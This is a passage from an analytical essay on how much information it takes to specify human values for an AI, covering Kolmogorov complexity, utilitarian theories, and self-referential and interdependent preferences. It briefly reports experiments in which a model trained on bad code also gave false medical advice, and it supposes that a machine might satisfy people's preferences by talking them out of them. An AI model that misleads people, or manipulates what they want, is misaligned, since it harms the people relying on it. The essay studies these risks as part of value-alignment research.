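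The other problem is the amount of computation. To show that the simulation is possible in principle, the post describes a hypothetical quantum computer that can simulate every atom in a human body. Because people form many of their values with other people, the computer would have to simulate whole societies for long enough to study them. According to the post, a very intelligent AI could probably find shortcuts that reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, but how many is unknown, and the amount of computation might still be absurd. The post also sets aside the suffering of the simulated people for the sake of argument.

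The extreme case is a hypothetical machine, described by Yudkowsky on Arbital, that re-runs evolution until something like humanity appears. It is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table. With 100 states and two symbols, the table has 200 entries. Each entry fixes which of two symbols to write, which of two directions to move in, and which of 100 states to enter next or whether to halt. Each entry therefore has 404 options and takes about 8.7 bits, so the whole table takes about 1,730 bits, or 217 bytes. Nearly all the detail in human values would come from running the machine. Nobody has found such a machine, and Yudkowsky only supposes that one might exist. The idea isn't absurd, because simple rules can produce complicated results if they run for long enough, and picking one species out of a hundred billion takes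 only 37 bits.

| What the programmers supply | Length | What the machine still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A 100-state machine that re-runs evolution | 217 bytes | Evolve and discard a hundred billion intelligent species |
| Genomes, biochemistry and climate data | About 10 gigabytes | Grow people and run their societies |
| The strengths and wiring of one brain | About 470 terabytes | Run that brain and record its judgements |

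Plain Kolmogorov complexity ignores the last column. Time-bounded complexity, written $K^t(x)$, accounts for it by measuring the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Increasing t can only lower $K^t(x)$ or leave it unchanged, because any program that finishes within the smaller limit also finishes within the larger one. Human values could therefore have a K of 217 bytes and a $K^t$ of many gigabytes for every t that a real computer could reach.

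Levin's Kt also counts running time, but only its logarithm, so even a very long computation adds too little to make this point. If re-running evolution took $10^{60}$ steps, Kt would add only about 200 bits, and the total would still be under 2,000 bits. A measure with a hard limit on running time is better for anyone who wants to build something.

No one seems to have a good estimate of $K^t$ for human values at a realistic deadline. The post's practical range of $10^8$ to $10^{12}$ bytes is for how much a cautious AI that already had a good language model would need to know about people before anyone could trust it to start learning the rest. The low end is based partly on what parents learn. A handful of good parenting books, perhaps 10 megabytes, can noticeably affect how well people raise children, so the post's guess for everything parents learn about the job is about 100 megabytes.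 The high end is a library with 100 well-illustrated, 1,000-page books on each of 100 subjects. A finished model of human values in a usable format "might be truly vast", according to the post.

### Innate structure or experience

Listing a brain's connections would take 470 terabytes, far more than the genome and a lifetime of learning contain, and researchers disagree about where the rest comes from. *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set* (2009) attributes nearly all of it to experience. It argues that an untrained brain must be describable in megabytes, because the description has to fit in the genome, while a brain with twenty years of learning needs terabytes. But a person learning 10 bits a second would take about 25,000 years to learn a single terabyte.

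*A Theory of Natural Intelligence* concludes that neither genes nor experience could supply the missing information. It puts the genome at about a gigabyte and what a person adds to permanent memory over a lifetime at a couple of gigabits. It proposes that neurons organise themselves into regular patterns, and that genes and experience only select among those patterns. The paper compares this to a Julia set, a fractal whose endless detail comes from a very short formula. If that is right, listing the connections one by one greatly overstates how complex a brain is.

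The disagreement depends largely on how much sensory input the brain retains. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a gigabit per second, or a terabyte in a little over two hours. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that the brain must learn a great deal from this input. He reasons that a person has about $10^{14}$ synapses but lives for only about $10^9$ seconds, and that only perception could supply enough information to set 100,000 synapses per second.

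Zheng and Meister think the brain retains much less information from the sensory stream. They cite experiments in which raising kittens among vertical stripes caused some rewiring in their visual cortex. Even if the cortex adapted perfectly to a world where lines cover only 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, it would learn only $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. This is convincing for statistics that are the same all over a scene, such as the mix of angles, but it doesn't obviously apply to learning what hundreds of particular faces look like. Hinton's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that synapses must be set more or less independently, which would be false if the self-organisation account is right.

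Mollica and Piantadosi doubt that counting bits will settle the debate over what is innate and what is learned, because strict innate limits on what a child can learn may provide little more information than the right innate biases. Even on the most nativist assumption they consider, that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to words, the matching requires $\log_2(40{,}000!)$ bits, or about 554,000.

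The balance between innate and learned values affects how much of a specification would apply to everyone. In his essay, Gwern leans towards the view that differences between people are small. In twin studies of thousands of traits, genes account for about half the variation on average, and shared family environment accounts for 17%. A standard genetic test covers about 500,000 common variants with three possible genotypes each, which fit in about 100 kilobytes. This doesn't mean that half of a person's values would fit in 100 kilobytes, because heritability only measures differences between people, and a specification for a machine that knew nothing about people would also have to include what they have in common.

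### A low-dimensional bottleneck

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, another forum post, argues that a machine can learn human values only because innate structure makes them vary along a small number of dimensions. It proposes that evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels, so that a small genetic change could adjust one behaviour without disturbing the others. The post takes the inconsistency of human values as a sign that this compression discarded information, whereas many people take it as a sign that human values are hopelessly complicated.

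The post supports this with a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches an expert and infers what the expert is trying to achieve. The formula assumes that the expert's goal is a weighted sum of k known features. The machine can then do nearly as well as the expert, to within a margin $\epsilon$ and with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if it sees m demonstrations, where

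$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the expert looks, and a value of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, learning a goal with 1,000 features requires about 21 billion demonstrations, and learning one with 10 features requires about 120 million. The post concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless, but that learning low-dimensional ones might only be hard.

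The calculation doesn't really support this. The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but the post treats it as the number required. A better method might need far fewer. The formula also assumes the features are already defined, but a feature such as "Is this friendship real?" could need a very long definition even if there were only ten features. When a commenter raised a similar point, the reply was that the description of each dimension can be long, "but not arbitrarily high".

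The proposal's more useful part is a test in which researchers would ask people to choose between pairs of options that bear on their values, and check how well the answers so far predict the next one. If about ten dimensions underlie the answers, predictions should improve quickly at first and level off after roughly 150 comparisons. That result would be good evidence that K(V|shared concepts) is small, at least for the kinds of choices tested, but poor evidence about K(V), because people would have used concepts learned over a lifetime to understand the questions.

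Commenters discussed much the same issue with language models. One pointed to experiments in which training a model to write bad code also made it give false medical advice, apparently through one or a few directions in the model's internal activity. The commenter suggested that morality might take very little information to represent. Another replied that a model probably has only a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number. The direction means something only because the rest of the network already represents the concept.

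The first commenter accepted this and suggested a different bound. A model with 8 billion parameters fits in 8 gigabytes and contains a decent approximation of goodness along with much else, so the approximation can't take more than 8 gigabytes. If so, this bound is far more practical than the genome's, because the model can give a judgement in seconds, without a civilisation having to develop first. The bound doesn't establish how good the approximation is.

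The most direct objection to the bottleneck is that a simple reward system can produce complex values. Steven Byrnes, whose picture of the brain the post builds on, talks of thousands of lines of pseudocode for the innate system that steers behaviour, or perhaps a few hundred kilobytes. But a neural network with a one-line training objective can learn very complicated things from complicated data, and the objector sees no reason why a brain couldn't do the same. The objector doesn't think human values are particularly simple, just "not so big they eat up all spare capacity in the human brain". An innate reward for affection could fit in a few lines of Byrnes's pseudocode, and that might be the only innate part of the woman's wish to keep the pear tree. She would have learned the rest from experience, including her attachment to the tree her father planted.

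## Preference utilitarians and other people with one dominant value

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. A person who wanted only that would seem to refute the mind-size thesis. She would remember as many songs and supermarket layouts as anyone else, but her values could be stated in one sentence. In the earlier example of the woman deciding whether to keep her father's pear tree or dig a pond, the preference utilitarian would want whichever plan best satisfied the woman and her neighbours, and would have no other opinion about trees or ponds.

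### Harsanyi, Hare and Singer

Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, reprinted two well-known defences of this kind of view, by the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher R. M. Hare. Harsanyi imagines someone choosing between two societies who has the same chance of ending up in any social position in either. With n positions, each has a probability of 1/n, so a rational chooser would pick the society with the higher value of

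$$W = \frac{1}{n}(U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_n),$$

where $U_j$ is the utility of the person in position j. Harsanyi calls a ranking by W a person's moral preferences. Her personal preferences usually give extra weight to herself, her family and her friends.

He also derives the sum from axioms. He assumes that each person's preferences, and the moral preferences of whoever is judging, are consistent enough for utility functions to represent them. His other assumption is that an outcome is morally better whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Harsanyi proves that the moral score must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with positive weights. The weights are equal if the judge treats people alike. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* cautions that the theorem may not support utilitarianism unless these utilities are connected to people's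 well-being.

Hare starts from the logic of moral language. Someone who says that a person ought to do something prescribes it for every identical situation, whichever role she herself would have in it. She should therefore imagine being each of the people affected, with their desires in place of her own, and give equal weight to equal desires. Hare concludes that she should maximise the total satisfaction of their desires.

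Peter Singer, who studied under Hare, brought the theory to a much larger audience with *Practical Ethics* in 1979. He weighs a being's interests by its characteristics, not its species, so animals count too. He has since changed his mind about the theory. In an interview on the podcast site Preposterous Universe, he explains that Hare treated impartiality as part of the grammar of moral language, which "wasn't really enough for me". Singer came to agree with the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick that people can judge rationally from a broader point of view than their own. He also became a hedonistic utilitarian, which means he now counts pleasure and suffering instead of preferences.

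### One large term and many small ones

People who accept one of these theories also want things for themselves. If all scores run from 0 to 1, such a person's utility function might be

$$V(x) = 0.99\,S(x) + 0.01\,P(x).$$

Here S(x) is how well outcome x satisfies everyone's preferences, P(x) is how well it suits her own projects and attachments, and the weights are invented. S has to count her personal wishes but not V itself, or the definition would be circular.

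The small weight does not make P any shorter. If her personal wishes take ten million bits to describe exactly, they take that many at any weight above zero. Wei Dai's post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* gives the example of an alien who has all the values of a typical human, plus an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to experience pleasure. As long as he can't do this, he behaves much like anyone else. If he passed his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe would become very simple, although his values are no simpler than a human's.

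So a dominant value makes a short approximation possible, but it doesn't reduce the exact K(V) by much, if at all. An AI that used S alone would choose outcomes that score within 0.01 of the best available by the person's own standards. This person is a counterexample to the mind-size thesis only if an approximation that good is enough.

Dai suspects that ordinary people may resemble the alien more than they realise. Most human desires would be fully satisfied long before a person had used the resources of a galaxy, and perhaps only a few could be satisfied further with more. If so, an AI with just those few values might deliver nearly everything people want. Dai is unsure whether this is true, and says it depends on how values combine. If some of the values that are satisfied early multiply the others instead of adding to them, an AI would need to have those values too.

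The weight of 0.99 may also be too high. Harsanyi says that moral preferences may have little influence on everyday behaviour, and that people consult them only in "possibly very rare moments" of impartiality. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky says that a mother doesn't need complicated moral philosophy to love her daughter. A mother who is a preference utilitarian presumably loves hers in the same way. If she would refuse to give up her daughter for a slightly larger gain to strangers, the weight on P is much more than 0.01. Preference utilitarianism would then be her moral view, but a poor description of what she wants.

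### A short rule that depends on everyone

The rule for calculating S is "add up how well this outcome satisfies each person, and divide by the number of people". The rule is the same length for two people as for eight billion. It is short given everyone's preferences, just as the ranking by weight took one line of code given a scale.

If the programmers had to include the preferences themselves, they would need $8 \times 10^{16}$ bits, or 10 petabytes, for eight billion people at the invented figure of ten million bits per person. Any overlap between people's values would reduce that total. Without overlap, it is about twenty times the 470 terabytes needed to list the wiring and connection strengths of one brain. By this count, the preference utilitarian's values would be far more complex than her own mind.

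The short figure is the right one for K(V), for the same reason that the sister's telephone number did not belong in V. People's preferences are facts about the outcome, and a full description of an outcome includes the brains in it. The utilitarian's values add only the rule for what to do with those preferences, so apart from P, her values really could be much simpler than her mind.

To apply the rule to the garden, though, a machine has to find out what the tree means to the woman, which depends on her father, her memories and everything else that made her values hard to specify. It has to do the same for her neighbours. Sen and Williams, who criticise utilitarianism, complain that it treats people like petrol tanks in an analysis of national consumption, where only the amounts matter. But they accept that how much utility a person gets typically depends on her attachments, aims and plans.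 The machine therefore needs those details to calculate each person's utility, even though it adds up only the resulting amounts.

Hare and Harsanyi both describe this step as close to simulation. Harsanyi says that people compare satisfactions by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes, education and psychological make-up. A machine might instead make predictions or ask people, but it would still need some model of everyone its decision affected. It would need to model the preference utilitarian herself only to work out P and her own small share of S.

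It would also have to check facts outside anyone's mind. According to *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, an outcome satisfies a preference when what the person wants is true, whether or not she knows it or feels anything. If the woman moves abroad and still wants the tree to stand, its survival counts even if she never hears of it again. The paper describes the utilitarian's task as creating a match between what people want and how the world is. A machine could also do this by changing what people want. Talking the woman out of caring about the tree might be easier than protecting it, so the rule would need another clause about which changes of mind to allow.

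None of this contradicts Yudkowsky's complexity of value thesis, because telling a machine to consult people's preferences is a meta solution, as he defines the term on Arbital.

### An attempt to write the rule in full

"Satisfy everyone's preferences" is short in English partly because the reader already knows what a preference is. On a personal website, niplav (2023) complains that most versions of preference utilitarianism don't explain where preferences are in the world or which physical structures have them. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld 2015) tries to specify both mathematically.

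His model world is a kind of cellular automaton, a collection of cells that change state at each time step according to a fixed rule. Nothing in such a world is labelled as a person. Oesterheld therefore treats every finite pattern of cells, at every moment, as a possible agent. For each pattern s and each utility function u, he asks how likely it is that u is what the pattern is "for". Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

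$$P(u|s) = \frac{P(s|u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

P(s|u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this pattern. It is high when the pattern is unusually good at bringing about what u favours. P(u) is the prior plausibility of u, and Oesterheld suggests a prior that favours functions with short descriptions. The value of a whole history h of the world is then

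$$\sum_t \sum_s \sum_u P(u|s)\,u(h),$$

where the sums run over all times, all patterns present at each time, and all utility functions. The formula doesn't need a definition of a person, or of consciousness. The intention is that a meaningless pattern will mostly get utility functions that score every history the same, and these make no difference to any choice.

The formula fits on one line, but no computer could evaluate it, because it sums over all possible utility functions and uses a prior that no program can calculate. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes something, so strictly speaking the formula has none. A usable version would have to approximate the formula, and specifying the approximation would add to the description. Applying it to the real world would also require complete information down to the level of particles. And P(s|u) depends on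 what counts as a rational choice, which decision theorists still dispute.

Oesterheld also worries that trivial patterns with trivial preferences might dominate the total. This is hard to check because nobody can calculate the total. The recommended prior is also a problem if human values are complex. In its usual form, such a prior halves a utility function's starting probability for each extra bit in its description. A crude, short account of what a person wants would start out far more probable than an accurate one that took ten million bits, and only very strong evidence from the person's brain could reverse this.

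### Twelve open questions

Even when everyone agrees what a preference is, the one-sentence rule leaves many choices open. The table gives twelve of them as yes-or-no questions.

| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Who counts | Do animals count? Do two identical copies of a person count twice? |
| Actual or informed preferences | Should the rule correct for false beliefs? Should it count what people will want later? |
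| Comparing intensities | Does everyone's scale have the same top and bottom? Do the risks people take show how much they want something? |
| Preferences about other people | Do wishes about a stranger's private life count? Do sadistic wishes count? |
| Possible future people | Is it good to create new people with satisfied preferences? Should the rule use the total instead of the average? |
| Infinite worlds | Is an infinite world better if a few lives in it go better? May the rule give less weight to distant people? |

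Twelve yes-or-no answers take only 12 bits to write down, but there are $2^{12}$, or 4,096, ways to answer, and each gives a different theory. Changing one answer can reverse a decision. Suppose a machine can create a world of ten billion people, each with a satisfaction of 0.8, or a hundred billion, each at 0.3. The totals are 8 billion and 30 billion, so the machine would create the larger population if it maximised total satisfaction and the smaller one if it maximised the average. Hare prefers the total and Harsanyi the average.

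They also disagree about sadists. Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. Hare counts a sadist's desires like any others, in proportion to their intensity. He argues that this will rarely lead to a bad result, because the victim's suffering is usually more intense than the sadist's pleasure, sadists can often find substitutes or even be cured, and letting them have their way has terrible side effects. He dismisses imaginary cases where these facts don't hold, because ordinary moral intuitions did not develop to deal with them. That defence is reasonable for people, who won't meet such cases, but a machine that could create minds might produce such a case, for example by creating a billion spectators who all enjoy the suffering of the same victim.

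Hare and Harsanyi agree that informed preferences are the ones that matter. Harsanyi defines these as what a person would want if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Choosing informed preferences takes one bit, but applying that choice may take more work than applying any other item in the table. A machine can ask a person what she wants now, but to find out what she would want under conditions that have never existed, it has to model how she thinks.

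Comparing intensities is hard because a person's choices don't fix the scale of her utility function. Suppose the woman prefers the tree by 3 units and her neighbour prefers the pond by 5, so the pond wins. If the machine doubles every number in the woman's utility function, the function still describes the same preferences, but now the tree wins by 6 to 5. Harsanyi suggests looking at the risks people take. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value winning at least a thousand times as much as he minds losing the $5. But this only compares one person's desires with each other. To compare different people, Harsanyi assumes they would react much alike once he has allowed for differences in taste, education and so on. He admits that no observation can test this directly.

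Some of the answers also need their own definitions. If sadistic wishes don't count, the machine has to recognise malice. Harsanyi mentions an earlier philosopher, Leonard Nelson, who wanted to count only "legitimate" interests but never gave a clear formal test for them. So the 12 bits cover only the choice between options that somebody has already defined, and the definitions could be much longer.

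People may not find fully acceptable answers to some of the questions. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley discusses proofs by ethicists that seem to show that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can respect all of people's strong moral intuitions. A preference utilitarian would have to decide which intuition to give up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists antisocial preferences, preference change and the problem of combining different people's preferences among the difficulties of aligning AI with human preferences. It argues that researchers can't really solve these difficulties while they treat preferences as the basis of value.

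### Whether reflection would leave people with simple values

Dai went further in the LessWrong discussion where he and Nesov debated the brain's complexity. He doubted that the evolutionary explanation of human motives shows that anyone's real values are complex, because much of what it explains could be mere behaviour that people would disown after enough thought. Perhaps a person's real values are the ones she would keep in reflective equilibrium, after making her judgements and principles fit together. These could be far simpler than her present motives, especially if she already feels strongly that morality should be simple. Dai suggested that such a person might do better to settle the exact form of utilitarianism and code it than to work on an AI that extrapolates what people would want.

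Another participant replied that the many utilitarians had not produced a theory precise enough to code in sixty years. They had no formal criteria for identifying preferences, pains and pleasures, beyond pointing at existing people and animals, and no clear way to compare infinite worlds. Where their theories gave no answer, they relied on intuitions about particular cases. Dai answered that utilitarians had little reason to be so precise until recently, and that some of the problems were new. He also thought it unfair to judge the plan without considering how hard the alternative was. Oesterheld's formula partly supports both of them, because it is much more exact than anything in Hare or Harsanyi but leaves out the parts a programmer would most need.

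The same participant warned that even a little uncertainty about each of many choices makes a mistake likely. A programmer with an independent 90% chance of answering each of the twelve questions above correctly would have a 28% chance of getting them all right. Dai wondered whether a person with no intuition about a question might be indifferent to it, in which case no answer would be a mistake. Some utilitarians could be indifferent to the question about identical copies. Indifference between totals and averages is harder to believe, because they lead to such different worlds.

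Several participants doubted that people who profess simple values would give up the rest. One expected most of them to keep their sympathy for other conscious people and their wish not to have an outside agent shape them too forcefully. Dai said that when he thought about these values for long enough, it became unclear why he would keep them. He argued that someone who builds a utility function out of her intuitions needs a reason to include a value, but not to leave it out. Others thought that some values would survive reflection because the people who hold them would want to keep them. For example, someone who wants to protect the people she loves will usually also want to go on wanting that.

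Whether people end up with simple or complex values after reflection may depend on whether they started with a taste for simplicity or a wariness of oversimplification. Dai accepted that people's reflections could diverge in this way. This helps his case, because an argument from shared human evolution then can't show that everybody's considered values are complex. It also means that a person's simple values may only reflect their initial taste for simplicity.

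That taste may be a mistake. One participant pointed out that the usual arguments for Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, apply to facts and not to values. A commenter elsewhere on the forum proposed applying the razor to values anyway by weighting a person's competing drives so that the combination has the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. But the simplest combination would usually give all the weight to the simplest drive, however much the person cared about the others.

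Singer's history shows the risk of coding an ethical theory into an AI soon. Over many years of thinking about ethics, he always held a simple dominant value, as Dai would predict, but that value changed from satisfying preferences to happiness. If he had programmed an AI in 1979 to satisfy preferences, it would have kept doing so after he changed his mind.

### Pleasure instead of preferences

The hedonistic utilitarian's rule is just as short, with "pleasure minus pain" in place of "satisfied preferences". Applying it requires somewhat less information about the world, because only experiences count. Whether the pear tree is still standing doesn't affect the pleasure or pain of a woman abroad who will never find out.

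*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that happiness is also easier to add up fairly. If two parents want their daughter to do well for her own sake, a sum of satisfied preferences counts her welfare three times, once through her own preferences and once through each parent's, while it counts an orphan's welfare only once. A sum of happiness would include any pleasure the parents took in their daughter's success, but not their wish for it.

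Harsanyi objects that people often care about things other than their own feelings. When someone gives a friend a present, the main aim is usually to please the friend. A rule that counted only feelings would be short, but it would leave out part of what most people want.

Pleasure is no easier to define than preference, as the Golem Genie's motionless humans showed. In *Towards a formalization of Hedonic well-being in physicalist world models*, Oesterheld (2018) starts from the idea that a person is well off to the extent that she believes her preferences are fulfilled, though he says this probably doesn't fully capture hedonic well-being. This definition also makes the modelling harder, because a machine has to work out what the woman believes as well as what she wants. It also implies that a convincing hologram of her father's tree would be as good for her as the tree.

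### How many people have a dominant value

niplav says that preference utilitarianism is very popular among utilitarians, but gives this as an impression and not as a count. The figures that came up in the comments on Dai's post about the alien are from the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, and they concern a different question. In that survey, 56.3% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, and 27.7% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics the gap was much smaller, at 42.5% to 38.2%. The commenter who raised the survey thought that realism and simple values go well together, because Occam's razor would apply to moral facts if there were any.

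Moral realism is only loosely linked to utilitarianism. A moral realist can believe in as many separate goods as Frankena listed, and an anti-realist can care only about other people's preferences. Even a direct count of utilitarians would be a poor measure of how many people have one dominant value, since someone can accept the theory and still put her daughter first. A better survey would ask people what they would give up to satisfy everyone else's preferences, and compare their answers with what they do.

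If even a few people passed that test, the complexity of values would vary from person to person in a way that the complexity of minds does not. Two sisters might have equally detailed memories of the same childhood. Describing what one wants from life might take ten million bits, while a few thousand bits, plus access to everyone else's preferences, would capture almost everything that mattered to the other.

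## Preferences that refer to the person who holds them

A person with one dominant value may still want to be there to see it fulfilled. For example, she might want only to satisfy everyone's preferences and to wake up tomorrow. The wish to wake up tomorrow is a self-referential preference, meaning that whether it comes true depends on the mind, identity or preferences of the person who has it. Such preferences make the strongest case for the mind-size thesis, because describing them seems to require describing the whole mind.

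### Everyday examples

Most people want to survive as themselves. A patient who agrees to brain surgery wants to be the person who wakes up afterwards, and she wouldn't accept being replaced by a stranger with her face, however healthy and happy the stranger was.

People also want to act from their own motives. A man who visits his mother every Sunday wants to go because he loves her, and he would be upset to learn that his sister had been hypnotising him into it. We often want the same of others. *Paradoxical Desires* (Jerzak, 2018) mentions Jennifer Aniston's character in the film *The Break-Up*, who wants her boyfriend to want to do the dishes.

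Other preferences, called second-order desires, are about which desires to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote in 1971 about a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. People have pleasant second-order desires too, such as the wish to enjoy running or to keep a sense of humour into old age.

Finally, people want others to respect their wishes because the wishes are theirs. Suppose the woman with the pear tree asks her brother to leave it standing. If he leaves it only because an estate agent told him mature trees raise house prices, she may feel that he ignored her, even though the tree is safe.

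Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that utility functions handle second-order desires and inner conflicts badly because they treat a preference as a black box that turns a situation into a choice. He cites an experiment in which children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and received the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five, although they understood the rule. A model built from their choices would represent them as wanting fewer treats.

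This is a good objection to inferring values from choices, but not to utility functions in general. A person's desires are facts about an outcome, so a utility function can score them like any other fact. The addict's utility function might assign 10 to a life without the craving, 6 to one in which he has it and resists, and 2 to one in which he gives in. We might never be able to infer those numbers from his choices alone.

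Many preferences also depend on whether the person continues to have them. Someone may want an ice cream later "if I still feel like it" and then lose the appetite. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, whose article the blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) discusses, say that such a desire is cancelled, and so neither satisfied nor frustrated. They treat every desire as having an object and a condition under which it applies, though for most desires the condition is trivial. The woman's wish for the tree might lapse if she stopped caring about it, or she might want her brother to keep it even then. A specification has to record which of these is true. This may take only one bit per preference, but it matters a great deal if someone offers her a pill that would make her content with anything.

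### When the description has to contain the mind

Suppose a person wants only one thing, that a mind exactly like hers should be running. Her utility function V gives 1 to any outcome that contains such a mind and 0 to every other outcome. Someone who had V, and unlimited time, could use it to reconstruct her mind M. They would list all possible minds in order of length, describe an outcome containing each one, and stop at the first that scored 1. The program for this search has some fixed length c, so

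$$K(M) \le K(V) + c.$$

The earlier objection to the mind-size thesis, that a person's judgements leave most of her mind undetermined, does not apply here. This person's judgements determine her whole mind, so V is as complex as M even though her only preference fits in one English sentence. Adding a short rule such as the preference utilitarian's would add almost no complexity.

But hardly anyone wants exactly that. Her mind will be slightly different tomorrow, and she doesn't regard going to sleep as dying. She wants someone sufficiently like her to continue, so V only has to contain the features she insists on. Landauer estimated that an adult remembers about a billion bits. If keeping the most important 1% of her memories would be enough for her to feel that she had survived, those memories would add ten million bits to V, or 1.25 megabytes. That is a lot to write by hand, but still far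 less than the whole mind.

Other self-referential preferences also vary in how much of the person we must describe to specify them. Specifying "I want to stop craving cigarettes" requires describing one craving, and much of that description would fit any smoker. If a woman says "I want to keep my sense of humour", she couldn't describe that sense of humour herself, and a description might draw on much of what she knows.

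A preference for acting from one's own motives raises a different problem. If a machine correctly predicts that the woman would choose the pond and digs it while she is still thinking, she gets the garden she would have chosen but doesn't get to choose it. An outcome satisfies this preference only if she makes the decision herself. The machine can leave her to decide without simulating her, but it has to distinguish the kinds of influence that count as leaving her alone from those that don't.

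### Self-reference and pointing

Referring to oneself takes little text. Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself: write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Programs can do the same. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which implies that any program can be given access to its own complete text. One way is to put a short header in front of the program. The header reproduces its own text by the same method, copies the text that follows it, and passes both to the program as data. The header is the same length whether the program has a hundred bits or a trillion, so self-reference adds only a constant number of bits.

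A mind that wants to continue therefore doesn't need to contain a second copy of itself. This doesn't fully answer the argument about survival, though, because a standalone utility function is a different program from the mind. The header would give V the text of V, which doesn't include her memories unless someone has put them there.

For one important preference, V's own text is enough. Many people want their values to live on, in their children or their students, more than they want their memories to. The earlier toy mind had a 10,000-bit program for scoring outcomes and 33,200 bits of telephone numbers. If it wants an agent that scores outcomes the same way to exist after it, V can point to its own text, and the wish adds a constant to the 10,000 bits. If it wants the telephone numbers to survive as well, V grows to about 43,200 bits. (The constant would have to include a way of recognising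 these values in another agent, which may not be short.)

When the person is available, a pointer such as "the person in this room now" is enough to identify them, even for someone who insists on including every telephone number. Without the word "now", a machine told to look after the person in the room could satisfy its instructions by letting someone else in and looking after them instead.

If the woman dies and somebody offers to rebuild her from letters and photographs, the machine can no longer compare the result with the original, so it needs a record of her to judge it. By the earlier estimate, a complete record would take about 470 terabytes, and someone would have to make it while she was alive.

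It also returns when the machine has to decide which changes she would survive. The number of altered synapses is a poor guide, since years of ordinary learning may change a great many, while a small stroke in the wrong place could leave her unable to recognise her children. A rule about time is no easier to choose. Suppose the rule requires each day's mind to be very like the previous day's. If up to a thousandth of her memories could change every day, she might have none of the original ones left in under three years and still count as the same person. If the rule instead compares every later mind with a fixed original, no five-year-old would count as the same person at fifty. Most people probably want something in between and couldn't say exactly what. A pointer to the woman doesn't settle this, although a machine could ask her.

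### Preferences that refer to each other

When two people love each other, each wants the other's preferences to be satisfied. Each person's utility then depends on the other's, so it isn't obvious that either has a definite value. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when interdependent utilities like these determine a single utility function for each person, defined over who consumes what.

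Suppose one sister gets 4 units of satisfaction from her own life and the other gets 2, and each adds half of the other's utility to her own:

$$u_1 = 4 + 0.5\,u_2, \qquad u_2 = 2 + 0.5\,u_1.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $0.75\,u_1 = 5$, so $u_1$ is about 6.67 and $u_2$ about 5.33. Starting from 4 and 2 and repeatedly updating both numbers gives 5 and 4, then 6 and 4.5, then 6.25 and 5, and so on towards the same answer. The updates converge even though the reference is circular, because each round adds less in total than the one before.

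Other weights give stranger results.

| Satisfaction from own life | Weight on the other's utility | Utilities that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0.5 each | 6.67 and 5.33 |
| 4 and 2 | 1 each | None |
| 0 and 0 | 1 each | Any equal pair |
| 4 and 2 | 2 each | −2.67 and −3.33 |

If each sister cares only and fully about the other's utility, as in the third row, then utilities of 5 and 5 satisfy the equations as well as −100 and −100 do, and nothing about either sister determines which pair is correct. The equations in the last row have a solution, but it makes no sense as a description of love, because both utilities are negative and giving either sister something she enjoys would lower both further.

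Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, study a more general model with the same structure. With weights a and b, at most one pair of utilities fits if ab < 1. This condition rules out feelings that keep reinforcing each other. It allows one person to care very strongly about someone who cares little in return, and it holds whenever one loves and the other hates. Even when it holds, there may be no pair that fits. In one of their examples, each person's weight on the other is always below 1 but approaches 1 as the other's utility rises or falls. For one combination of actions, the two utilities then keep raising each other without limit.

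Their model also shows how untangling such preferences can make them longer. Suppose the woman with the pear tree cares about a friend, and the friend and the friend's husband care about each other. The woman has never heard of the husband. With weights of 0.5 throughout, solving the equations gives

$$u_{\text{woman}} = g + \tfrac{2}{3}f + \tfrac{1}{3}h,$$

where g, f and h are the satisfactions that the woman, the friend and the husband get from their own lives. Her utility function now includes everything that pleases a man she doesn't know exists. Heifetz and colleagues make a similar point when they warn that the untangled version may not be the most natural account of such feelings. "Half of whatever my friend's utility is" describes her concern accurately and briefly, but the description only works if the friend's preferences are available.

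The same arithmetic applies to preference utilitarians. In the earlier example one of them gave a weight of 0.99 to everyone's satisfaction and 0.01 to her own projects, and the first term had to leave out her complete utility function to avoid a circle. In fact the circle would do no harm. If everybody had that utility function, and the first term were the average of everybody's full utility, then averaging both sides would give

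$$\bar{V} = 0.99\,\bar{V} + 0.01\,\bar{P},$$

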